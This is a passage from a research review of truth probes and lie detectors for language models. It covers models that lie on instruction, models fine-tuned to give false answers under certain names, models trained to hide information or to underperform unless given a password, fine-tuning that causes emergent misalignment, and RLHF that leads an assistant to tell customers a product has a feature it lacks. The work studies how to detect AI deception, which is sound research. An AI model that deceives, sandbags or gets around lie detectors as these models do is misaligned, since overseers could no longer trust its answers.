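The significance of finding the truth inside a model depends on whether the model needed it to produce the falsehood. A model told to lie can't be reliably wrong about new true-or-false statements without working out the right answers, so a successful probe confirms what the behaviour already implied. Similarly, a model that copies permuted labels has to recognise which class a text belongs to. Role play doesn't require the model to work out the truth. For example, it can answer as a Ptolemaic astronomer by drawing on what Ptolemaic astronomers wrote, without using modern astronomy. The fact that some probes still separate truth from falsehood in role play is therefore more informative, and the failure of others is less surprising.

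Instructed lies also differ from lies a model learns to tell because the prompt orders the model to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, replaced the order with an incentive to deceive and used another model to judge which of Llama-3.1-70B's responses were deceptive. Over the response tokens, the directions for instructed and uninstructed deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with about 0.01 expected for unrelated directions. Probes fitted on uninstructed deception classified instructed deception with 98% balanced accuracy, while probes fitted on instructed deception reached at most 89% on uninstructed deception. When the probe also had to distinguish inventing facts from leaving them out, a probe fitted on instructed deception correctly identified only 16% of the uninstructed inventions.

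Lies the model was not ordered to tell also became detectable later than ordered ones. A probe's balanced accuracy on them was only 53% at the last token before the response, compared with 93% over the response itself. An order to lie is already in the prompt, but a model with only an incentive to lie may not commit to lying until it starts writing.

Luikham's incentive is still in the prompt, but a model trained to lie may need no cue there. Existing comparisons with trained models give conflicting results. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probe gave the same reading on reward-trained and instructed liars that played equally well, while the detectors in *Did you lie?* did much worse on trained models than on instructed ones. The tasks may explain the difference. Jayabahu's models had to reverse a new random bit in every conversation, so they still had to use the true bit after training. A model that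 learns a fixed set of false answers could store "Sydney" as the capital of Australia without ever retrieving "Canberra".

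## Models fine-tuned to answer falsely only in some contexts

Fine-tuning can teach a model to give false answers even when the prompt contains no instruction to lie and no mistaken claim from a user. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, December 2023), largely the work of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reported the founding experiment on such models. The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". They then tested whether a probe fitted only on "Alice" prompts could still recover the right answers on "Bob" prompts. The setup imitates a future in which a model has knowledge its supervisors lack, and they can check its answers only on easy questions.

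### Two names and twelve false rules

Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Every question has a true label and a second label, often false, that follows a fixed rule. Two of the datasets work like this:

| | Addition | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the stated sum correct? | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? |
| Position of the name | after the sum | before the sentences |
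| Rule for Bob | accept the result if it is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | go by whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "nobody" |
| Measure of difficulty | size of the smaller number | how badly a set of other models predicts the answer |

The right answer for "25 + 13 = 48" is "False", but Bob's rule gives "True" because it raises the first digit of the true sum, 38, by one. For "25 + 13 = 38", the right answer is "True" and Bob's is "False". For "25 + 13 = 35", both are "False". Many of the other rules are shortcuts a careless person might take. Bob places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, takes a region's largest city for its capital, and accepts a book's author if the first name is right.

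Mallen and colleagues chose such rules because they resemble plausible mistakes. The rules also make a stronger test than flipping the true labels, which would have required the model to work out the truth in order to reverse it, as an order to lie does. A model can work out whether a city lies east of Greenwich without considering its latitude. If a probe still recovers whether the city is in the northern or southern hemisphere, the model has represented a fact that it didn't need for its answer. The arithmetic rules are an exception, since recognising 48 as a distorted 38 presumably requires computing most of the correct sum.

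Mallen and colleagues started with eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters: six Pythia models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each dataset, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each copy learned to answer for both Alice and Bob in a single round of training, usually with LoRA.

### Fitting under one name and testing under the other

The researchers fitted probes at every layer, usually on 4,000 examples, and tested them on 1,000 others. They called the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". The four main tests were these:

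| Probe fitted on | Probe tested on | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's questions, true labels | Bob's questions | whether the probe follows the truth when the model's answer doesn't |
| Bob's questions, Bob's labels | Alice's questions | whether the false rule's answer stays readable when the model is truthful |
| Alice's easy questions | Alice's hard questions | whether the probe works beyond the questions people can check |
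| Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | whether it works when both things change at once |

On Alice's questions, the model's answer matches the truth, so these questions have the label ambiguity described earlier. For the first two tests, Mallen and colleagues therefore averaged the AUROC only over questions where the true label and Bob's label differ. An AUROC near 1 means the probe's scores track the true labels, and one near 0 means they track Bob's labels.

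Probes fitted on Alice's questions continued to follow the truth on Bob's, rather than the model's output. Probes fitted to Bob's labels also failed to track the output on Alice's questions, which the model was answering correctly. Together, these results suggest that the model represents both answers under both names, and that the name determines which one it gives.

Before the experiment, Mallen and colleagues had considered two alternatives. One was that a model represents each character's answer only when that character is present, which would make the truth unreadable in Bob's contexts. The other, which they called the "chameleon" hypothesis, was that the model always represents the truth, or whatever a typical person would say, and distorts it to suit the character. The results for Bob's labels count against a simple version of the chameleon hypothesis, because the distorted answer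 was also readable where the model didn't need it. So the persistence of the truth in Bob's contexts doesn't show that the model gives truth a special status, since a model might represent a feature like a city's longitude whichever character is present.

### How much of the gap the probes recover

To compare probes across datasets, Mallen and colleagues measured the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovers:

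$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor comes from a final-layer probe fitted to Bob's labels on Bob's questions, and represents the answers the model gives for Bob. The ceiling comes from a final-layer probe fitted to the true labels on Alice's questions, and represents the model's truthful answers. Recovery is 0 if a probe predicts the truth no better than the floor, and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

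In the hardest test, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, the average floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, so it recovered

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} = \frac{0.26}{0.34} \approx 0.76,$$

or about three quarters. Mallen and colleagues report 75%, and rounding accounts for the difference.

The floor is well above 0 because Bob's rules often give the right answer. For example, a region's largest city is often its capital, and on the dataset about capitals the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. When the gap is that small, small differences in AUROC change the recovery a lot. A logistic regression probe with an AUROC only about 0.04 below the floor had a recovery of −93%. Mallen and colleagues therefore average the AUROCs before computing recovery.

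| Probe fitted on | Probe tested on | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 89% |
| Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 75% |
| Bob's questions, with true labels | other questions of Bob's | 98% |

The 98% comes from the final layer, where the AUROC is 0.862 in Bob's contexts and 0.867 in Alice's. Almost all the information about the truth that a linear probe can find in Alice's contexts is therefore still present in Bob's, even at the final layer. When a probe fitted on Alice's questions does worse than this, it is probably because its direction transfers imperfectly to Bob's contexts.

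The 89% and 75% come from logistic regression on *contrast pairs*, the best of seven methods. This method appends each of the two possible answers to the prompt, records the activation at each answer, and gives the probe both vectors side by side. An ordinary logistic regression probe at the end of the prompt recovered 81% and 68%. Mallen and colleagues warn that the fine-tuning data did not cover the position where the contrast-pair method reads activations, so the method's success depends on how the model generalises to that position.

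The scores on individual datasets show that truth remained readable even when the name came first and the model didn't need the truth to give Bob's answer. In the arithmetic prompts the name comes last, so the model's activations over the sum can't depend on whether it is "Alice" or "Bob", and the final position could simply retrieve a verdict reached earlier. The inference and sentiment results help rule out this explanation, because in those prompts the name comes first and Bob's rule only requires looking for certain words. In the transfer from Alice to Bob, the contrast-pair method still recovered 98% of the gap on inference and 92% on sentiment, compared with 71% to 94% on the five arithmetic datasets.

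Recovery in the hardest test also rose with the capability of the base model. This is mildly encouraging for using such probes on stronger models, although the largest model tested had only 12 billion parameters.

### Choosing a layer without seeing the lies

A probe's success depended heavily on its layer. Early layers carried little signal. Logistic regression probes in the middle layers followed the truth on Bob's questions, but those in later layers were unpredictable and sometimes followed the model's answer instead. Jayabahu later found the same pattern across layers in models rewarded for deceiving a rival.

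A developer can't choose the layer by checking which probe catches the most lies if there are no labelled lies to check against. Mallen and colleagues propose a rule that uses only held-out questions of the kind the probe was fitted on. It takes the earliest layer $l$ at which

$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \;\geq\; 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5),$$

where $\text{AUROC}_{\max}$ is the score at the best layer. If the best layer scores 0.90, the threshold is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.88$, and the rule selects the first layer that reaches it. They call this the *Earliest Informative Layer*, and all the Alice-to-Bob recoveries above use it.

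The rule avoids the late layers but can choose one that is too early. For the plain-sentence probes of Poulis and colleagues, it would have picked one of the early layers where the probes fail on negation, because that failure doesn't show up on held-out plain sentences. Mallen and colleagues also based their rule partly on where their own probes transferred best, so its good performance on the same models is not an independent test.

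Nor does good transfer at a layer show that the model uses what the probe reads there. To test this, Mallen and colleagues reflected the activations across the plane at right angles to the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - 2\,\langle h - \mu,\, w\rangle\, w,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $w$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. The reflection reverses the sign of the centred score and leaves every other component of the activation unchanged. If the model relied on this direction, its answers should change. Reflecting along difference-of-means directions disrupted the answers to Bob's questions much more than reflecting along logistic regression directions, in line with what Marks and Tegmark had found. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where probes transferred best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that the altered activations may have confused the later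 layers, so the test doesn't settle whether the model draws on the truth when it answers for Bob.

### Probe type, prompt wording and full fine-tuning

Two of the seven methods, CCS (the consistency method of Burns and colleagues) and contrastive representation clustering (CRC), need no truth labels for fitting. CRC subtracts the activations for the two possible answers and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. Like CCS, it does not determine which end of its direction means "true", so Mallen and colleagues used labelled examples to choose.

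The two unsupervised probes, CCS and CRC, each recovered 54% of the gap when transferred from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, less than any of the supervised methods. In principle, their advantage is that a developer can fit them on every question, including those that nobody can answer. When Mallen and colleagues fitted them on every question, recovery fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for CRC. Usefully, the unsupervised probes rarely switched to following the model's answer. If one worked well on Alice's easy questions, it usually worked on Bob's hard ones too, whereas a supervised probe could be excellent on the first and fail on the second.

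Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions and used Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". On Bob's hard questions, it was fairly common for a direction to track either the truth or Bob's answers with reasonable accuracy. A moderately good AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a method has found an unusual direction.

The main experiments used one prompt wording per dataset. For Mistral 7B, the researchers also tried at least ten wordings per dataset and a version that put varied text inside a standard frame ending "Is the statement factually correct?"

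| Method | One wording | Varied wordings | Varied text in a standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63% | 70% | 57% |
| Difference of means | 74% | 74% | 78% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| CRC | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| Average of all methods | 63% | 41% | 61% |

Most of the drop in the average comes from the unsupervised methods, which fell to almost nothing when the wording varied. Ordinary logistic regression improved slightly. Mallen and colleagues' summary, that varied wording makes the truth harder to extract, therefore fits the average but not every method. The methods probably differ because the unsupervised ones look for any consistent or dominant difference between paired texts, and varied wording adds more such differences, while labels keep the supervised ones on the truth.

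LoRA makes only a limited change to a model, so it might preserve representations that heavier training would destroy. Mallen and colleagues repeated the experiment with full fine-tuning, in which all the weights can change, on every model except the largest. Average recovery was 53%, compared with 56% for LoRA. Recovery fell more for some methods, such as difference of means (from 68% to 57%), but rose for CCS (from 53% to 58%). LoRA alone therefore doesn't explain why probes can read the truth in these models, at least when the training data contain both names.

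### Detecting the switch instead of the truth

A supervisor may only need a warning that the model is no longer answering truthfully. Mallen and colleagues built an *anomaly detector* to provide one. For each question, it lists the probe's scores from all layers. It learns the typical pattern of these lists from Alice's easy questions, then measures how far a new question's list departs from that pattern. The best versions, fitted without any of Bob's questions, separated his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

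The figure probably overstates what the method can do. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that every normal example contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. They replaced the two names with 16 names for each role, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested the detector only on names absent from its fitting data. With Mistral and a detector that reads activations directly, the extra names made detection equally hard or harder on every dataset but one.

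Results after the change varied widely by dataset. The AUROC for Llama, averaged over many kinds of detector, was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the arithmetic datasets but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other reported datasets. This is partly because Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on some datasets, including the one about hemispheres. But detection was also poor on the population and sentiment questions, where Llama did learn to do so. The detectors also seem to respond to something other than falsehood. For Mistral, the same activation-based detector averaged 0.83 on questions where both roles call for the same answer and 0.79 where the answers differ. If it were detecting false answers, it should have done better on the second group.

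Names don't cause the same problem for the truth probes. In the transfer test, the probes are fitted only on questions containing "Alice" and tested only on questions containing "Bob". The name therefore can't help a probe separate true from false within either set, and if it shifts the scores on all the "Bob" questions by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same.

Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe fitted to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. Its average AUROC for telling the two roles apart in Mistral was only 0.64, and it was below chance on addition. Evidently, the model's representations of answers produced by a rule such as raising the first digit of a sum don't much resemble its representations of misconceptions, even though both are false.

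### The same test on a recurrent network

All these models are transformers, which can attend to every earlier position in the text, whereas a recurrent network processes the text in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) repeated the Alice-and-Bob experiment on Mamba 2.8B, a recurrent model, and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They fine-tuned each model on 11 of the tasks.

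Logistic regression probes transferred from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. Difference-of-means probes scored 0.78 and 0.75. The anomaly detector, using logistic regression probes, was somewhat weaker on Mamba, at 0.79 against 0.84 on the transformer. The differences are weak evidence about which design keeps the truth more readable, since there was only one model of each kind, but the basic result clearly doesn't depend on attention.

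These figures are plain AUROCs rather than the share of a gap recovered, so a high average can include datasets on which there was little to recover. On the capital-city questions, Mamba's own answers for Bob already scored 0.91 against the truth, better than the logistic regression probe's 0.83. The book-author questions are more informative, because the model's answers scored 0.21 and the probe 0.79. On subtraction, the model's answers also scored 0.21, but the probe scored only 0.56, barely better than guessing. Probes of every type were close to chance on modular addition and squaring, where even Mamba's truthful answers to hard questions were mediocre.

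### What training on "Alice" may have preserved

Every one of these models also learned to answer truthfully for Alice, so fine-tuning kept reinforcing the computation of the right answer in the same weights that process Bob's questions. One efficient way to produce both behaviors is to compute both answers and select one near the output based on the name. If a model does this, a probe would find the truth in Bob's contexts because the same computation produces the truthful answers in Alice's.

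Johnston and colleagues observed that during training their models often learned to answer correctly first, and only later to answer differently for the Bob-like names, which fits this account. The correct labels may have created some of the knowledge that the probe later found, since the base models were not necessarily good at the tasks beforehand.

Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning taught each model only two sets of answers, which had little competition for space in the activations. They consider it implausible that a model trained on ordinary text keeps every person's opinions readable in every context. They also say their design leaves out one kind of dishonesty, in which a model always uses a single procedure that doesn't track the truth but happens to agree with it wherever people can check. Such a model would have no truthful mode on which to fit a probe, and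 no switch between modes for an anomaly detector to detect.

This design is closer to the case of a model trained on data of mixed quality. Mallen and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned on code that sometimes has security holes. The model may learn to write insecure code when the prompt resembles the poor examples, while still representing whether code is secure. A probe fitted on code that experts have reviewed might then detect security holes in other code. This requires enough good code in the training data for the model to keep learning the difference.

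More recent research has questioned whether models trained this way lie at all. *Did you lie?* reviews seven families of trained models, including "password-locked" ones that imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. For several families, the developers had confirmed only that the behaviour changed with the context. Such a model may have learned to respond to a cue without holding a belief that contradicts its answer. The same could be true of Bob's answers. A probe that finds the correct hemisphere shows that the fact can be decoded, but the model may have learned only that prompts with "Bob" should be answered using longitude.

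*Did you lie?* also includes a comparison in which fine-tuning seems to have made lies harder to detect. Some of its models use grammatical forms in French translations that assume the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. When a system prompt produced this behaviour, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Across all 13 models trained to hide something, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.65, even though the researchers refitted it for each model. This result doesn't contradict the Alice-and-Bob experiments, because these are lie detectors and not truth probes.

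The main limitation is that the model must still answer truthfully in some contexts, which favors keeping the truth readable. Using larger models or more names would not change this. Fine-tuning on false answers alone, with no Alice examples, removes that requirement.

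## Models fine-tuned to give false answers everywhere

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B only on wrong answers, with no name in the prompt to signal when the truth was required. They mainly wanted to know whether this training makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They also measured what the model treats as true in three ways, which gave conflicting results.

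### Five grades of wrong answer

The questions covered school arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. Following a system prompt, the model wrote a wrong answer to each question. It then rewrote the answer three times, with instructions to make it more wrong each time. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the versions into five groups. They deleted the system prompts before training, so the training text consisted of ordinary questions followed by confident wrong answers. A dataset of correct answers served as a control.

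The researchers repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, it answers Madrid in the mildest group, London in the middle group and "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" in the most extreme one. For an arithmetic problem whose answer is 108, the three answers are 110, 324 and 240. Although 324 is further from 108, 240 is in the most extreme group because the answers are graded by how badly the reasoning fails, and its working takes 10% of 480 to be 240.

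Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used LoRA to train a separate copy of the model on each group. They then asked the copies open-ended questions unrelated to the training subject and counted the misaligned answers. One set of questions came from Betley and colleagues, who first described emergent misalignment in 2025, and the other from work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The share of misaligned answers was 4% after training on the mildest arithmetic errors and over 60% after training on the worst. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the misalignment, because scores on the MMLU benchmark fell only slightly and the drops did not correlate with how wrong the training answers were.

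In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the training answers less probability relative to the correct ones. The correlation was above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions. This alone is little evidence about belief, because the answers the model considered least likely are also the most absurd. Someone who places the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is more obviously joking or lying than someone who places it in Madrid, and the model may be learning to imitate that kind of speaker.

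### Where the three readings come apart

The researchers first asked each trained model held-out questions, let it answer freely, and graded the answers for wrongness as before.

The second is a multiple-choice question whose six options are the correct answer and one answer from each of the five groups. The researchers rotated the options so that each appeared under every letter, then averaged the probability the model gave each option across the rotations. The third is a linear truth probe, scored by how well it separates correct answers from wrong answers of a given grade.

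| Reading | Original model | Model trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers | not trained to be wrong | about as wrong as the training answers |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | prefer the truth, most clearly over the wrongest answers | still prefer the truth |
| Truth probe | separates the wrongest answers from the truth most easily | separates answers of the trained grade less well, especially at high grades |

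In many of the experiments on prompted models, the output changed while at least some probes still recovered the truth. Here the probe's readings move in the same direction as the free answers, while the choice probabilities stay where they were. Those probabilities, which are the model's chances of replying "A", "B" and so on, are also part of its output. A researcher who used only the probe might have concluded that training had eroded the model's grasp of the facts, while one who used only the choice probabilities might have concluded that it had not.

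The preference for true answers on multiple-choice questions may have survived because the training included no questions of that kind, only worked solutions and short sentences. A model can learn to end its arithmetic solutions with a wrong number without changing how it picks letters in multiple-choice questions. If so, the surviving preference shows that the model can still use the right answer in some tasks, but not that it uses the right answer when it writes a wrong one.

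The probe's decline is harder to interpret. The model may now represent answers like those it was trained on as less false. Alternatively, the probe may partly track how probable a text is, and training makes such answers more probable. The truth direction may also have rotated, as it did in models with emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, so that a probe fitted before the training no longer matches it.

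*Knowingly Wrong* does not specify, in its main text or appendices, whether the probe was frozen or refitted, which matters a great deal for that last possibility. If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues froze a probe fitted on the original model, rotation alone could produce the result. The models trained on the answers that were most wrong are also the most misaligned, and so perhaps the most rotated. If they refitted the probe on every trained model, the lower scores would mean that even the new probes separated the trained falsehoods from the truth less well, which would be a much stronger finding. Testing both kinds of probe on the same models would easily settle the question.

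Correct answers in the training data may help a model keep information about the truth, so a probe may recover less of it when every answer is false. A comparison with the Alice-and-Bob models fits this idea, because a refitted probe found almost as much information about the truth in Bob's contexts as in Alice's. But the two studies used different models, questions and probes, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained no model on a mixture of correct and wrong answers. Adding correct answers in varying proportions would test the idea directly.

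### Changing one fact

Nobody is likely to fine-tune a useful model on thousands of absurd answers, but developers do update models with individual facts that contradict what the models learned before. A model cannot distinguish a true update of this kind from a false one. In their second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore changed one fact at a time. Of 20 candidate facts, they kept the 12 that the original model clearly represented as true, including the British vote to leave the European Union and Germany's legalisation of cannabis.

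For each fact they wrote 120 questions that did not presuppose either version. The Brexit questions included a request for a pub quiz about Britain and the EU, and a question about using a British phone plan in Paris. Qwen3.6-27B then answered them under one of three system prompts:

- The *true* prompt described what had happened and told the model that it knew this with complete confidence.
- The *instructed-false* prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, always on the basis of one false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false.
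- The *immersive-false* prompt described a world in which the false claim was true, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

The researchers again deleted the system prompts before training, so the model trained only on questions and answers, without an order to lie or a description of another world. Both false datasets also asserted the same falsehood at similar length, so their effects must have differed because of the wording or content of the answers.

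To measure how much of the original fact survived, the researchers ran true and false statements about it through the trained model and scored each with a linear truth probe. They took the difference between the two averages and divided it by the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts:

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}.$$

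Before training, this margin measures how strongly the probe favours the true version. Afterwards, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call it the *surviving belief in the true fact*. With invented numbers for Brexit, it works like this:

| Model | Average score, "Britain left" | Average score, "Britain stayed" | Standard deviation on unrelated prompts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
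| Trained on instructed-false answers | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Trained on immersive-false answers | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

The margin is positive until the implanted claim scores as high as the truth, then turns negative if the claim scores higher. The division makes margins comparable across facts. It also keeps the margin from changing just because training scaled every score. If every score doubled, the top and bottom of the fraction would both double and the margin would stay the same.

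All the models trained on instructed-false answers asserted the false claim on held-out questions, but they differed in how much of their margin for the true fact survived. Across the facts, a larger surviving margin went with more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions.

The wording of the training answers also mattered. The main text reports less misalignment from immersive-false than from instructed-false training on 11 of the 12 facts. In the appendix, immersive-false training produced less misalignment on all 12 facts for the Betley questions and on 11 for the AISI questions, with a tie on a fact about mitochondria. The gap was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and it almost vanished for some recent events, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel prize. Most of the models trained on immersive-false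 answers had negative margins, meaning the probe ranked the implanted claim above the truth. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a claim as true, relies on a similar idea, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test it.

### Does surviving belief cause the misalignment?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that a model that asserts a claim it still represents as false has an *internal inconsistency*, which generalises into wider dishonesty and misbehaviour. If they are right, a truth probe could warn developers, before they deploy a model, that an update has taught it to state a claim without representing it as true.

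The correlations rest on very few facts. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.77 across 12 facts has a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.93. The correlation of 0.96 is less fragile, but it is unclear whether it includes Pluto, which the researchers treat as an exception because it is more misaligned than its margin predicts. They first report 0.96 for the facts in general, then repeat it later with the note "excluding Pluto". With so few facts, leaving out the one that fits worst can change the correlation considerably.

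They also used the truth probe to choose the facts. The 12 they kept had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the original model, and the others scored 0.4 or less, so the exact cut-off is unimportant. Excluding facts the model never believed makes sense in an experiment that measures how much of a belief survives. But the rejected facts were all events after the model's training data ended, which is what developers most often need to teach a model. The experiment therefore covers only updates that contradict what the model already knew, not those that add new knowledge.

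A more serious difficulty is that the probe results relate to misalignment in opposite ways in the two experiments. When single facts changed, the most misaligned models were those in which the probe still separated the truth from the falsehood. When whole subjects changed, the most misaligned models were those trained on the most incorrect answers, and in those models the probe separated the trained falsehoods from the truth *less* well. The term "internal inconsistency" covers both results only because its meaning changes. In the first experiment it mainly means that the choice probabilities disagree with the other two readings, and in the second it means that the model's answers disagree with the probe.

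The two results might be compatible if the truth direction rotated and the researchers used a frozen probe. Rotation would lower the probe's scores most in the most misaligned models, as in the first experiment. In the second experiment, it would shrink those models' positive margins and so weaken the reported correlation, not create it. The single-fact result would then be the more trustworthy of the two, but this idea remains speculative until someone compares frozen and refitted probes on these models.

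Comparing the two false datasets comes closest to an experiment that manipulates belief, but the datasets differed in more than their effect on belief. At the same margin, immersive-false training produced less misalignment than instructed-false training, so something besides the margin must matter. The two sets of answers also differed in wording. A simple classifier that counted words told them apart with 89.3% accuracy, although its accuracy was only 59.6% on a fact it had not been trained on.

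A finer comparison used *persona vectors*, directions in activation space associated with character traits. Both false datasets scored higher than their true controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The researchers conclude that such vectors detect the falsehood but can't predict which dataset will misalign the model more. Their appendix qualifies this conclusion, since the instructed-false answers scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts examined there and higher on dishonesty for four. A model might learn a slightly evasive or compliant manner from these answers and generalise from that, regardless of what it still represents about Brexit. Content filters would not help a developer spot the problem. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most about 2% of any false-fact dataset, compared with 76% of the bad medical advice and 97% of the risky financial advice.

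*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some evidence against a strong general effect. It describes mid-sized models trained on their own plausible but false reasoning. Training on true and false reasoning usually had nearly identical effects, and even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew only weakly increased unrelated dishonesty. This may be compatible with *Knowingly Wrong*, where the mildest arithmetic errors also produced little misalignment. But a model should often know that a plausible falsehood is false, so a contradiction between what it knows and what it answers does not seem to be enough to produce a strong general effect.

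*Knowingly Wrong* used supervised LoRA for all its training, and its main results come from one model, although the first experiment also worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B. A better test of the causal claim would vary the model's belief while keeping the training text the same. One could first get a model to represent "Britain stayed" as true, then train both it and the original model on the same instructed-false answers. If the misalignment occurs because a model still represents those answers as false, only the original model should become misaligned.

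### Detectors on models trained to hide something

A model can also learn to lie about one subject in every context while answering truthfully about everything else. Such a model never gives truthful answers on that subject for a probe to learn from, so it resembles the single-fact models more than the Alice-and-Bob ones. Researchers have mainly used lie detectors on these models instead of truth probes, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether the truth can be decoded.

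In November 2025 Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary on the teaching site DAIR.AI, the study covered five settings in which models make statements they believe to be false, and simple methods worked best. Asking a model separately whether one of its own statements was a lie detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. General honesty training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. According to *Did you lie?*, the study also found that instruction-pair probes, the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced, performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

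A model that can identify its own lies when asked must have some information that distinguishes them. A probe can miss this information because it was fitted on the wrong examples, or because the information forms only when the model is asked. If the lie is about a publicly known fact, the model may also identify it simply by checking the statement against what it knows, as it would check anyone else's.

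*Did you lie?* gives detailed figures for its 13 models trained to hide something. The researchers refitted every detector on each model, using lies told under instruction, and set the cut-off so that 1% of ordinary replies would raise an alarm. They compared the results with those for instructed lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
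|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using yes-no replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On the trained models, the two probes rank lies above honest answers equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.75, but their balanced accuracies differ by 13 points. The instruction-pair probe's accuracy is therefore close to chance largely because its cut-off no longer suits the new answers. Its scores are still useful for comparing answers within one model, but not for a developer who has to choose a cut-off in advance.

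*Did you lie?* found an error in the code that set the threshold in the original work on this probe. Correcting the error lowered the share of deceptive responses the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

Training does not fully explain the instruction-pair probe's failure either. In the test where models hide the user's gender, the probe was also near chance when a system prompt produced the same behaviour without any training, so it seems ill suited to this type of lie. Fine-tuning is the likelier cause of failure only for the probe applied to the reply to "Did you lie?", which worked well on the prompted version.

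More training data and larger detectors may recover much of what these probes miss. *Telling FIBS* reports that probes trained on 163,016 conversations were highly effective in this setting. In one test, such probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a whole model as a lie detector. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie included in the training data, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types.

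### Training for approval

A model can also learn to state falsehoods from training that contains none. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. If users prefer good news, the model is rewarded for giving it, whether or not it is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth.

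The assistant in their experiment helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature, such as 5G support. A table in its prompt states that the cheapest product has the feature, states that it lacks it, or leaves the matter open. Liang and colleagues recorded how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the assistant's table shows | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | Claims the feature is present, after RLHF |
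|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

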